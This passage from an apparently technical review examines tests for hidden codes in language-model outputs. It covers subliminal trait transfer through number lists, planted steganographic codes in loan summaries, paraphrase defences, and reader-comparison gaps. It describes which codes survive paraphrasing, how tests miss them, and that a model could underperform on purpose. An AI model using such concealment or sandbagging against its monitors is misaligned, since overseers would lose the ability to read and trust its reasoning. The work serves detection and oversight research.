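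Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. A model that loves owls and one that loves cats would continue most number lists identically, but at a few positions one would write a different digit. Such positions are rare in ordinary prose too. *Imprinting* (2026) compared a teacher that avoids harm with one that accepts it and found that about 2% of positions were divergence tokens.

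The test changes the training loss and leaves the text alone:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

When $m_t$ is set to zero at the divergence tokens, the student still reads them but does not learn to produce them. The text is unchanged, so unnatural edits cannot explain a fall in transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that masking these tokens mostly removed the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training only on these tokens preserved the transfer. It also measured how unevenly the signal is spread by comparing each token's probability with and without an owl-loving instruction. On average, the five most affected tokens in each sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference.

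Dong and colleagues masked only the first position in each list where the teacher differed from the untrained model, which was under 6% of the tokens. After masking, 55% of the transfer remained with 10,000 lists and 84% with 60,000. The first divergence token is therefore far from essential when there is plenty of data. This does not contradict Schrodi and colleagues, because later divergence tokens were still in the loss.

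Schrodi and colleagues also tried paraphrasing, and transmission fell. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites this as evidence that paraphrasing data destroys the signal. According to Gisler and colleagues, however, Schrodi and colleagues paraphrased the student's task prompts, so the result mainly shows that the student needs to train in a context similar to the teacher's.

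The instruction given to the student during testing also affects whether the trait appears. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, under an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that instruction, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. A researcher who tested only the usual instruction would have concluded that the preference had not transferred.

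### When the teacher writes the paraphrase

Unlike number lists, sentences can be paraphrased. In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher could pass on a preference while paraphrasing text that another model had written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as a description of how microscopes work. GPT-4.1 nano, told to love a particular animal and to preserve the meaning exactly, then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. A control teacher did the same without the instruction about animals.

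The researchers kept only paraphrases that a separate model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness, and removed any that contained words connected with the animal. A second judge rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed. Students from the same base model then trained on 10,000 examples:

| Animal | Increase over the control student (points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 |
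| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

Two of the five preferences transferred strongly. The increase for owls was not statistically significant. The increases for elephants and wolves were significant but small, and another training run might give different results because the statistical test accounts for variation between questions, not between training runs.

They repeated the test with sentences that insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student's preference still rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A control student trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant increase, so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the result. The researchers could not rule out very slight differences in meaning, and no humans independently checked the paraphrases.

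Gisler and colleagues' experiment differs from the scrubbing test, in which an independent model rewords the suspect text to remove a possible code. Here the suspect model chose the final wording, so the paraphrase added the signal. The result shows that even a faithful paraphraser can add its own traits to a data set, but not that scrubbing fails. This matters for experiments that retrain models on paraphrased reasoning, particularly when the paraphraser and the student share a base model.

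Independent paraphrasing has failed to remove some traits from natural-language data. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a hidden bias survived even when another model reworded every example. Unlike the number lists, though, this data keeps traces of ordinary meaning. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer into an embedding, subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences. For a GPT-4.1 teacher that favoured the United Kingdom, the words nearest to this average included "telly", "bloke" and "chap", although a filter had removed explicit references to the country.

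Their method identified the topic of a bias with a correlation score of 0.83 when it had a clean copy of the teacher for comparison and 0.46 when it did not, where zero is chance and 1 is perfect. A paraphrase that preserves meaning could also preserve such a faint bias towards a topic, so a trait's survival after paraphrasing does not imply that it is encoded independently of meaning.

### Noise in the weights and related traits

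The number lists raise a harder question about where their signal comes from. A cat lover might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, which would be a link through meaning. Or the model's weights might connect cats with certain numbers by accident. In August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe tried to distinguish these explanations by adding random noise to each matrix of weights $W$:

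$$W\leftarrow W+\sigma\,\text{std}(W)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\text{std}(W)$ is the standard deviation of the matrix's values, and $\sigma$ was 0.10 for a Gemma model and 0.15 for a Llama model. The same noisy copy served as both teacher and student. The researchers reasoned that noise should obscure links the model had learned from text, which would weaken transfer, but also create new accidental links shared by teacher and student, which would strengthen it.

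Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, averaged over ten random versions of the noise. Hadley and Gultepe infer that accidental structure in the weights plays a key role, though they do not claim it is the only cause. The inference is plausible, but noise could also make a student easier to change through training. Giving the teacher and student different noise would test the inference more directly, because the extra transfer should then disappear if it depends on accidental structure that the two models share.

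Hadley and Gultepe also argue that, because the links are accidental, a tiger lover and a lion lover need not produce similar numbers. An October 2026 study complicates this. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher with trait $z$ changes the student's probability of every related answer $z'$:

$$SL(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}\right]$$

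Here $q$ is a question such as what the student's favourite colour is. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald. In 75.3% of the 900 combinations of teacher trait and experimental setting, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait gained the most about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 30 by chance. In all 30 settings, transfer to other traits was stronger within groups of similar traits than between groups.

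Similar traits also tended to shift the teacher's numbers in similar ways. The correlation between this similarity and the pattern of transfer was 0.63 for colours, but only 0.28 to 0.36 for cities, animals and trees. So the signal seems to contain information about the broader category as well as the specific trait.

The two studies may be compatible. A model's link between green and a particular number could be accidental, but if the model represents emerald and green similarly, it would link emerald to that number too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal state. Removing that vector while the teacher wrote its number lists eliminated nearly all the transfer. Hadley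 and Gultepe found no such vector in students of instructed teachers, but they looked for one by calculating it from a different kind of prompt.

The student's preference becomes more specific with more data. Dong and colleagues found that students of a teacher that preferred tigers could at first lean towards lions. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 teachers, but with 40,000 this was true for 14. A small pilot that tests only for the intended trait could therefore miss the effect.

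### Reading the data and training on it

The training method can also determine whether the trait appears in the student. Nief and colleagues found transfer only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights, and not when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast using 25,800 lists from a model with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, however, the latter student also acquired a strong preference for cats, so the 3% result did not show that the data was free of the trait.

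Cloud and colleagues' remaining control replaced training with reading. They put examples from the teacher in a model's context and also asked other models to judge the data. Hadley and Gultepe report that neither method revealed the trait. If $D$ is the data and $q$ a question about animals, the two kinds of reader are

$$p_\theta(\text{owl}\mid D,q)\quad\text{(reading)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta_D}(\text{owl}\mid q)\quad\text{(training)}$$

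where $\theta_D$ stands for the weights after training on $D$. A model that reads the lists keeps its weights fixed and has to recognise the pattern. Training requires no recognition, because thousands of small weight changes can add up in the same direction.

Hadley and Gultepe found a similar contrast inside a model when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector. The model's internal states as it processed the data did not correlate with the bias, but the gradients, which give the direction in which training would change the model, did correlate with it.

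Some automated searches can recover a trait that ordinary reading misses, without training a student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches a data set for its hidden trait and recovers prompts that reflect it. The method worked on pairs of preferred and rejected answers that researchers had selected to carry a trait, even across different models.

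A dependency can thus be absent when a model reads a text but present when it trains on that text. Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it works tests only for dependencies that affect reading. To test for those that affect training, researchers need to train student models on the original and altered data, using the base model, training method and amount of data that developers intend to use.

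## 2026: checking the tests on models with planted codes

Roger's model trained on paraphrased reasoning did almost as well as the one trained on the originals, but the paraphraser might have left a code in place. To judge how likely that is, researchers need to run the test on a model with a planted code, where they know the code is there. They also need to run it on a model without a code, to check for false alarms.

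A score can also separate two models clearly but rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two reasoning models on science questions for which a hint had changed the answer. One model mentioned the hint more often, which the researchers took as an outside sign of more faithful reasoning. All their scores clearly separated the models, but one, a KL-based measure of how necessary the reasoning was, ranked them in the opposite order to the one expected. The score may not be at fault, since mentioning a hint is an imperfect standard, but the researchers could notice the conflict only because they had an outside standard to compare the scores with.

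### Three planted faults and three scores

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested three scores on versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. They trained one version to write encoded reasoning, one to show internalised reasoning and one to reason post hoc. A fourth, trained on ordinary reasoning, served as the control.

The models solved three kinds of puzzle: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates and business days, and finding the largest connected block of 1s in a grid. A small Qwen model solved 15% to 18% of these puzzles without reasoning and at least 92% with it. Reasoning had raised accuracy on AQuA by only 15 points, so a broken code should be much easier to notice on these puzzles. These figures are for Qwen, and reasoning may help OLMo more or less.

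All three scores use the logarithmic formula described earlier, which compares the probability $p$ of the model's answer after its own reasoning with the probability $p'$ after an intervention. Necessity measures the effect of telling the model not to reason, and substantivity measures the effect of replacing its reasoning with reasoning about a different puzzle. For both, a large drop in probability gives a score near 1. Paraphrasability measures the effect of rewording the reasoning and has the opposite sign, so a large drop gives a score near −1.

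They predicted a different pattern for each fault:

| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |

On all three puzzles, each score detected the fault it was meant to detect. Necessity identified the post-hoc model, paraphrasability identified the encoded model, and substantivity identified the internalised model. The other results fit expectations less well. Substantivity should have stayed the same in the encoded model, but at the last checkpoint it was still shifted in one direction on the calendar puzzles and in the opposite direction on the grid puzzles.

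The sign of encoded reasoning also weakened after the early stages of training, most visibly on the grid puzzles. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train the encoded and internalised models without losing accuracy, and think this may explain some of the departures from the predictions. Another possibility is that the encoded model kept writing in code but stopped relying on it. The test is meant to determine whether the answer depends on the code, and planting a code guarantees only that the text contains one.

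Their published example of encoded reasoning shows the difficulty. The code uses sea creatures for digits, with plankton for 0, minnow for 1, salmon for 2 and tuna for 3. The grid has two neighbouring 1s and is otherwise all 0s, so the model should have written about two minnows. It wrote about a salmon and a tuna (2 and 3) but still gave the correct area, 2. It may have counted the two creatures, ignoring what they stood for, or it may have gone back to the grid. A direct check would be to change one coded digit in each of many such chains and see whether the answers change to match.

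The other two planted faults closely resemble the interventions that detect them. The post-hoc model's prompt states the correct answer, so the model doesn't need its reasoning. The internalised model learned to write about a different puzzle before answering, and the substantivity test replaces its reasoning with text about a different puzzle. Such text would be off-distribution for an ordinary model, but this model was trained to produce text like it. The results show that the scores work when the fault and the intervention match this closely. A model that developed the same faults without anyone planting them could produce a much weaker signal.

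### Large scores and small changes

The size of a paraphrasability score is easy to misread. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the natural logarithms are −0.105 and −1.204, and the score is

$$\frac{\log p'-\log p}{-(\log p'+\log p)}=\frac{-1.204+0.105}{1.204+0.105}\approx-0.84$$

That large score reflects a large change, since the model went from nearly always giving the answer to giving it less than a third of the time. But a barely noticeable fall from 0.99 to 0.95 still scores −0.67, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. The first fall makes the logarithm about 11 times as large and the second about five times, and the formula maps both ratios to scores between −1 and 0.

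The averages for the encoded model were much smaller than this. The mean was −0.048 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the paraphraser, −0.037 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and −0.020 with Gemini in a mode that varied the length of the paraphrase. For a model that is 90% sure of its answer, −0.048 corresponds to a fall to about 89%.

The standard deviations, 0.04 to 0.06, were about as large as the means or larger. An effect of −0.048 averaged over a hundred questions would be distinguishable from zero, but one could learn very little from the score for a single chain of thought. This variation makes it hard to use the score to check a model's outputs while people are using it, which is one use Liu and colleagues suggest. The score is better suited to their other suggestion, tracking the average during training.

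If the model needed the code and the paraphrase destroyed it, scores should be closer to −0.8. The model may not have needed the code much, as the salmon and the tuna suggest. Or the code may have survived, since a paraphraser that has to preserve meaning has little reason to replace "plankton".

### Six codes in loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues directly measured how well codes survive. They used invented loan applications in which the bank accepts every English applicant and rejects every Welsh one. A model writes a summary of an application without mentioning nationality. In a separate run, the same model reads only the summary and decides whether to accept the applicant. Income, expenses and other financial details predict the right decision only about 70% of the time, so a reader that does much better must be getting the nationality from the summary.

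The researchers planted two codes in the format of the summary, two in its wording and two in its meaning. With the original summaries, the reader was right every time. They then had a model paraphrase 1,000 summaries for each code, under two sets of instructions. The mild instructions, adapted from Roger's, were to standardise the style but keep every detail. The aggressive ones were to break up any pattern in formatting, word choice or sentence structure while preserving the meaning.

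| Code (English applicants / Welsh applicants) | Carried by | Reader's accuracy after mild paraphrase (%) | After aggressive paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals / in lower case | Format | 100 | 61 |
| Numbered list / list with dashes | Format | 96 | 74 |
| "Employment" / "job" | Wording | 84 | 38 |
| Active voice / passive voice | Wording | 50 | 52 |
| Neutral summary / sceptical memo with invented risk headings | Meaning | 100 | 95 |
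| Education and job in a good light / in a bad light | Meaning | 100 | 100 |

The mild paraphraser left five of the six codes readable at 84% to 100%. It did not remove even a code as crude as capital letters in the headings. This casts more doubt on the tests that used Roger's original instructions than on Anthropic's later tests, which used new instructions.

The aggressive paraphraser did much better on format and wording. For "employment" and "job", the reader's accuracy fell to 38%, which is worse than guessing. The paraphraser must often have swapped the two signals, so a new model trained on these paraphrases could learn the reversed code and be right 62% of the time.

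These results are compatible with those of Roger and Greenblatt, who found in 2023 that very little hidden information got through a paraphrase. The message here is a single bit, English or Welsh, and the summary can repeat it in every heading or sentence. Roger and Greenblatt's limit of about 3 bits per kilobyte leaves room for that. A code that helped a model through a long calculation would have to carry many different bits, and protecting each of them by repetition would be harder.

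### What the aggressive paraphraser damaged

For each code, Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 originals with their paraphrases and judge whether the content had survived. The model judged that it had in 97% of cases with the mild instructions. With the aggressive instructions, it found that 16% of the summaries overall, and 24% of those with the "employment" code, had lost or changed something. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of $18,742. Others rounded 12 years of work up to "a decade and a half" or replaced "full-time" with "permanent".

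To find out whether such errors affect decisions, they paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to a reader that had learned to judge loans from ordinary summaries. Its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while its accuracy on those it should have accepted rose slightly. The researchers attribute the drop to vague wording that removes the details, such as high expenses, that count against an applicant.

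So testing a model by paraphrasing and retraining can miss a code or suggest one that isn't there. If the two retrained models do equally well, both may have learned a code that survived the paraphrasing. If the model trained on paraphrases does worse, the cause may be mistakes like the one about monthly expenses.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the procedure is a poor way to look for encoded reasoning, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They tested the paraphrasing step but did not retrain new models on the results, and researchers could use controls like theirs to reduce the ambiguity. Once a paraphraser has brought the active and passive code down to chance, a null result with that paraphraser is some evidence against similar codes. Researchers can also paraphrase text known to contain no code to estimate the ordinary damage, then compare that estimate with any drop in accuracy.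 Neither control helps with kinds of code that researchers have not thought to plant.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They planted their codes with explicit examples, and a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to destroy. They say their results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not that it always will. The loan task is synthetic, and a loan summary offers more ways to slant the meaning than a mathematical solution does, although even in mathematics the choice of which method to try first could be a signal. A real code might also combine several channels, while each of theirs used one.

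Another limit is that neither set of planted codes shows how the tests would perform on a model that reasons in code while its text looks innocent. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes this concealed reasoning from hiding a known message in a text and from reasoning in openly illegible text. The loan summaries are hidden messages, which the reader receives without reasoning in code, and the sea creatures are an example of reasoning in an openly strange style. Concealed reasoning would be the most troubling of the three for someone monitoring a model. It proved harder for models to learn than the other two, and the paper's researchers knew of no earlier demonstration of it.

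The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about checking faithfulness tests in general. Cases with known answers are valuable, but what counts as the right answer depends on the task and how it was constructed.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose changing the reader instead of the text. They give the same text to the suspected reader and to a comparison reader, called the sentinel, which should be about as capable but should not know the code. If the suspected reader gains more from the text than the sentinel does, the text contains something that only the suspected reader can use.

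Let $A_R(x)$ be the best accuracy that the suspected reader $R$ can reach on some task without the text $y$, and $A_R(x,y)$ the best it can reach with it. With $S$ for the comparison reader, the gains and the steganographic gap are

$$I_R=A_R(x,y)-A_R(x),\qquad I_S=A_S(x,y)-A_S(x),\qquad \Delta=I_R-I_S$$

Measuring gains instead of accuracy matters when one reader is already better at the task. Dividing the gap by $I_R$ gives a normalised gap, $1-I_S/I_R$, which is the share of the suspected reader's gain that the comparison reader misses. For example, with the list code, the suspected reader was right 100% of the time and the comparison reader 66%. If both would otherwise have guessed, with 50% accuracy, their gains are 50 and 16 points, so the gap is 34 points and the normalised gap is 0.68.

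For the loan summaries, the comparison reader was a model that had learned the task from 1,500 ordinary summaries. The researchers measured the gap before and after paraphrasing:

| Code | Comparison reader's accuracy, original text (%) | Gap, original text (points) | Gap, mild paraphrase | Gap, aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading case | 48 | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| List format | 66 | 34 | 29 | 8 |
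| "Employment" / "job" | 73 | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active / passive | 74 | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Sceptical memo | 52 | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Good / bad light | 72 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

On the original text, the gap was between 27 and 52 points for every code, including the two that neither paraphraser removed. One would expect a gap of about 30 points, because the code always gives the right decision and the finances give it about 70% of the time.

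The negative gaps show how completely the suspected reader had come to depend on the code. Once a paraphrase destroyed the code, the suspected reader made worse decisions than a reader that relied on the finances. A gap at or below zero after paraphrasing therefore does not rule out a strong dependency on the original text.

All six loan tests contained a code, so they cannot show how often the method raises a false alarm. A separate experiment by Anwar and colleagues is more useful for that. They trained models to track coin flips, some of which used code words for heads and tails. When the same model served as both the suspected reader and the comparison reader, the normalised gap was about zero. When the suspected reader had the larger of two codebooks and the comparison reader had none, the gap was 0.92. But the size of the gap was hard to predict from the codebooks. In each of two other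 pairings, the comparison reader lacked two code words, yet the gaps were 0.29 and 0.70.

### When the gap is misleading

The 52-point gap for heading case is too large for the code alone to explain. The comparison reader was right only 47.8% of the time, although the summaries still contained the financial details that should have taken it to nearly 70%. It had been trained on short lists, and it responded to these long, cautious summaries by accepting almost everyone. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65.2%, which reduces the gap to about 35 points. This is the same off-distribution problem as before, except that here the text was unfamiliar to the comparison reader without having been edited.

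For the sceptical memos, the gap stayed at about 50 points after rewriting. Anwar and colleagues think this is because the invented risk headings misled the comparison reader, while the suspected reader ignored them. This explanation does not fit well, because a sceptical memo should push a reader towards rejection, which was the right decision for every Welsh applicant. Something about the style may still have confused the comparison reader.

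A more capable comparison reader does not always solve the problem. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 wrote its reasoning in a cipher, and the task was to find a secret value that the reasoning mentioned. For the most heavily trained version, the normalised gap was 0.20 with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the comparison reader and 1.00 with the newer GPT-5. However, GPT-5 often returned an empty reply to enciphered text, possibly because of its safety training. The test does not distinguish between failing to attempt the task and being unable to do it, so the figure of 1.00 does not show that GPT-5 could make nothing of the text.

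A comparison reader that is too weak can produce a gap where there is no code at all. The researchers give a simple example in which the right answer $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the text is just a noisy measurement of it:

$$Z=Y+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

A reader that answers 1 whenever $Z$ is above one half will be right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a reader that always answers 1. This 19-point gap appears even though nobody has hidden anything. The researchers recommend trying several comparison readers of different ability, because a gap that remains with the best of them is stronger evidence of a code.

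The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in solutions to mathematics problems but left the digits unchanged. There was almost no gap when the task was to find the answer, because the comparison reader could work it out from the numbers, but the gap was large when the task was to say whether the text contained a remark about being evaluated. Hidden information unrelated to the task, such as a watermark identifying the company that made the model, produces no gap.

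Even the right task can give a gap of zero if the test leaves out information the suspected reader needs. Suppose the text contains an encrypted bit $S=Y\oplus W$, which is 0 when the answer $Y$ equals some other bit $W$ and 1 when it does not. If $W$ is random and neither reader knows it, decrypting $S$ gives no information about $Y$, so the suspected reader has no advantage. If the suspected reader learns $W$, it can work out $Y$ exactly. $W$ could be a feature of the world that is present when people use the model but absent from the laboratory, or the model's own estimate of whether somebody is testing it.

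The test would probably also miss the number lists that pass on a preference for owls. Both readers in these experiments read the text and answered immediately, and models do not pick up the preference just by reading such lists. To adapt the gap to training data, a researcher would have to compare two student models trained on that data.

### Is a code carried by meaning hidden?

A loan officer who reads that an applicant's degree makes her overqualified understands the sentence and can see that it counts against her. Because people can understand an unfavourable judgement, relying on it is not a hidden dependency. But the officer cannot see that the writer judged the applicant unfavourably because she is Welsh. The summary omits the reason for the judgement, much like the reasoning that argued for a professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

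On this view, the paraphrasers did not fail by preserving the two codes carried by meaning, since a faithful paraphrase has to preserve them. The stronger evidence against the mild paraphraser is that it left three of the four codes carried by format and wording largely readable.

Anwar and colleagues use a different definition, under which a text is steganographic if the comparison reader cannot use what it carries. In another version of the loan task, they trained a model to write in a negative tone about English applicants, whom the bank now always rejected, and in a positive tone about Welsh ones. An ordinary model without this training predicted the decision from the summaries as well as the trained one did, at 88%, so there was no positive gap. Neither model could tell the applicant's nationality from a summary. The researchers call this a public code and do not count it as steganography.

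The code that puts education and job in a good or bad light works in nearly the same way, yet it produced a gap of 28 points, probably because the comparison readers were different. In the tone experiment, the comparison reader was an ordinary model, which took a negative summary as a reason to reject. The comparison reader in the six-code experiment had trained on ordinary summaries, where the finances were the best guide, and it may have learned to pay little attention to tone. If so, whether the same slanted summary counts as steganographic would depend on what the comparison reader had learned to ignore.

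A public code may also become private. Anwar and colleagues point out that a similar model in an earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues first used tone, then switched after much more training to a private code that an untrained model could read less well.

Some codes carried by content are more like a choice of synonym than a slanted judgement. Suppose summaries always mention income before employment for one group of applicants and after it for the other. Each statement is true and means what it appears to mean, and people would consider the order meaningless. A paraphraser could remove this code by shuffling the facts, without changing anything the loan officer needs to know.

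## How much each test can detect in images, text and reasoning

Every test can miss a hidden dependency or give a false alarm, depending on what it removes from an output and what else it damages.

| Test | What it removes | What else it damages | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise | Faint differences between neighbouring pixels | Fine visible detail, if the noise is strong | A fragile network with no hidden signal | A coarser or stronger signal | One extra pass through the second network per noisy image |
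| Paraphrase | Wording, and some formatting | Numbers, qualifications, expressions of doubt | Lost content, or a style the model finds strange | A code in the order or choice of facts, or one repeated many times | One rewrite and one new answer per text |
| Filler replacement | Everything the reasoning states, but not its length | The answer format, and the model's usual context | A gain from a changed prompt and not from extra computation | Questions that are too easy or too hard, or the wrong filler | One short answer per question and type of filler |
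| Resampling | A sentence and everything after it | Very little, but meaning and wording change together | Chance differences between small sets of runs | A feature that appears in every run | About 100 continuations per sentence |
| Retraining on paraphrases | Wording in the training examples | The same content as paraphrasing | Lost content, or a style that is harder to learn | A code that survives, or one that neither new model learns | About 10,000 rewrites and at least two training runs |
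| Reader comparison | Nothing, since only the reader changes | Nothing in the text | A comparison reader that is weak or unused to the style | The wrong task, or an effect that comes later | Questions with known answers, and two readers tested with and without the text |

Reader comparison avoids damaging the text, but Anwar and colleagues list three requirements for it: researchers must be able to give both readers the same text, they must be able to observe the responses without real-world harm, and any hidden content must affect behaviour during the test. They think reasoning text meets all three, though the third would not be met if a model stored a hidden instruction and acted on it much later.

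The gap also depends on how close each reader comes to its best performance. Bad prompting can cause a false alarm if it weakens the comparison reader, or a miss if it weakens the suspected reader. The suspected reader can also cause a miss by deliberately underperforming. One easy check is to give the comparison reader more time to reason. When Anwar and colleagues did this with their coin-flip code, the reader worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank.

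Resampling long chains takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations, and the results for each sentence are still imprecise. If about half the runs end in a given answer, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two sets of 100 is about 14 percentage points. For their résumé experiment, Macar and colleagues instead collected 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged over sentences with similar meanings. This gives a reliable average for a type of sentence but little information about any single sentence.

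### Why images are the easiest case

Chu and colleagues set the amplitude of their image noise in brightness levels and its smoothness in pixels, so anyone who repeats their test can make the same change. Their graph of $V$ against amplitude includes the line $V=\varepsilon$, where the reconstruction changes by as much as the noise. A curve far above that line means that the network amplifies the noise.

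A reconstructed image has nearly 200,000 numbers, each of which can be slightly or badly wrong, so averaging over 50 photographs was enough to draw a curve. Fifty right-or-wrong answers from a language model contain much less information. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores, each based on 50 answers, is about 16 percentage points.

Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much a meaning-preserving edit changes a text. Liu and colleagues have paraphrase settings of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but nobody knows what share of a code each setting would remove. Their software also switches to synonym replacement if both its paraphrasing services fail, so the strength of the change could vary unnoticed within an experiment.

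The amount of wording changed does not show whether a paraphrase removed a hidden code. Anwar and colleagues measured the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words between each summary and its paraphrase. With the mild instructions, the overlap was almost the same for the code in heading case (0.57) and the code in active and passive voice (0.56), yet the first code survived completely and the second disappeared. With the aggressive instructions, the overlap for the code that described education and jobs in a good or bad light fell to 0.18, but that code also survived completely.

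### Reasoning can repeat or repair what was removed

A model that continues reasoning after someone deletes an idea can restate it or find the answer another way, whereas an image does not restore a faint signal after someone adds noise. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removing one step from a chain with $k$ independent routes to the answer disrupts at most $1/k$ of those routes.

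The share of reasoning steps that are redundant varies greatly between experiments. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted single steps from long mathematical reasoning by four models and found that at most 8.9% of steps were critical. For three of the models, the share of critical steps was lower on the harder of two problem sets, where the chains were longer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that 91% to 93% of steps were necessary on mathematics for two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Its example chain has only three steps, so chain length may explain much of the difference. A null result from deleting one step of a long chain is therefore weak evidence that the step did nothing.

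A more sensitive measure can help. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* also measured how far each edit moved the model's internal states at later steps, because single edits hardly ever changed the answer. This measure is graded, like reconstruction error, but a change in internal state does not necessarily affect the answer.

Paraphrasing too rarely can also miss a code. A model could reason in a hidden code for several pages and then state the result in plain words. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a paraphrase at that stage would destroy the hidden steps but preserve their result. The test therefore has to paraphrase the text before the model has used the code to reach its result.

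### What a gap of zero rules out

Suppose a model answers 1,500 questions with its original reasoning and 1,500 with paraphrased reasoning, with an accuracy of about 80% each time. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1500}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1500}}\approx 1.46\text{ points}$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.9 points. So even if the two measured accuracies are identical, paraphrasing could have lowered the true accuracy by nearly three points.

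The hidden dependency could be much larger, because the paraphrase may have removed only part of the signal. Let $D$ be the accuracy the model would lose if the whole signal disappeared, and $r$ the removal fraction. If lost performance is proportional to removed signal, the expected gap is $rD$. For an observed gap $\hat g$, the upper limit on the dependency is

$$D_{\max}=\frac{\hat g+1.96\,SE}{r}$$

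With an observed gap of zero and a removal fraction of one fifth, this is $2.9/0.2$, or about 14 points.

Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, made a similar calculation but got a smaller number. He thought paraphrasing had broken at least 20% of any link between wording and later reasoning, so he multiplied the observed gap of 1.4 points by five and put the contribution of encoded reasoning at no more than about 7 points. This scales the observed gap rather than its upper limit, which is about 4.3 points at an assumed accuracy of 80%. Five times that limit is about 21 points, which is three times his bound but still well below the more than 50 points that reasoning added in his experiment.

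Anwar and colleagues' results give some idea of realistic removal fractions. Their reader was always right before paraphrasing, and guessing would be right half the time, so $r$ can be estimated as the share of that 50-point advantage that paraphrasing removed. With the mild instructions, which they adapted from Roger's, $r$ was 0.32 for "employment" and "job" and 0.08 for the list format. At these values, a gap of zero in the example with 1,500 answers would be compatible with dependencies of about 9 and 36 points, respectively.

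The removal fraction $r$ was zero for heading case. The expected gap is therefore zero whether $D$ is 0 or 50 points, so a null result provides no evidence about the dependency. More questions would only give a more precise estimate of the effect of a change that does not alter the code.

The margin also differs from the smallest effect a test is likely to detect. In the example, the true gap would have to be about 4.1 points for the test to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At a removal fraction of one fifth, that corresponds to a dependency of about 20 points. Detecting a true gap of 1.4 points with the same probability would take nearly 13,000 independent answers per arm.

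Many experiments are much smaller. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) began with 100 questions for each of three models. It estimated that a sample of that size had only a 25% chance of giving a significant result for the model with the largest gap, 8.8 points. Another model's gap of 1.6 points would have required more than 5,000 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from tool failures, usefully reports such limits beside its null results. The differences in its control experiments were all under three points, but the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 17 to 23 points, and it warns against treating the results as proof of no difference.

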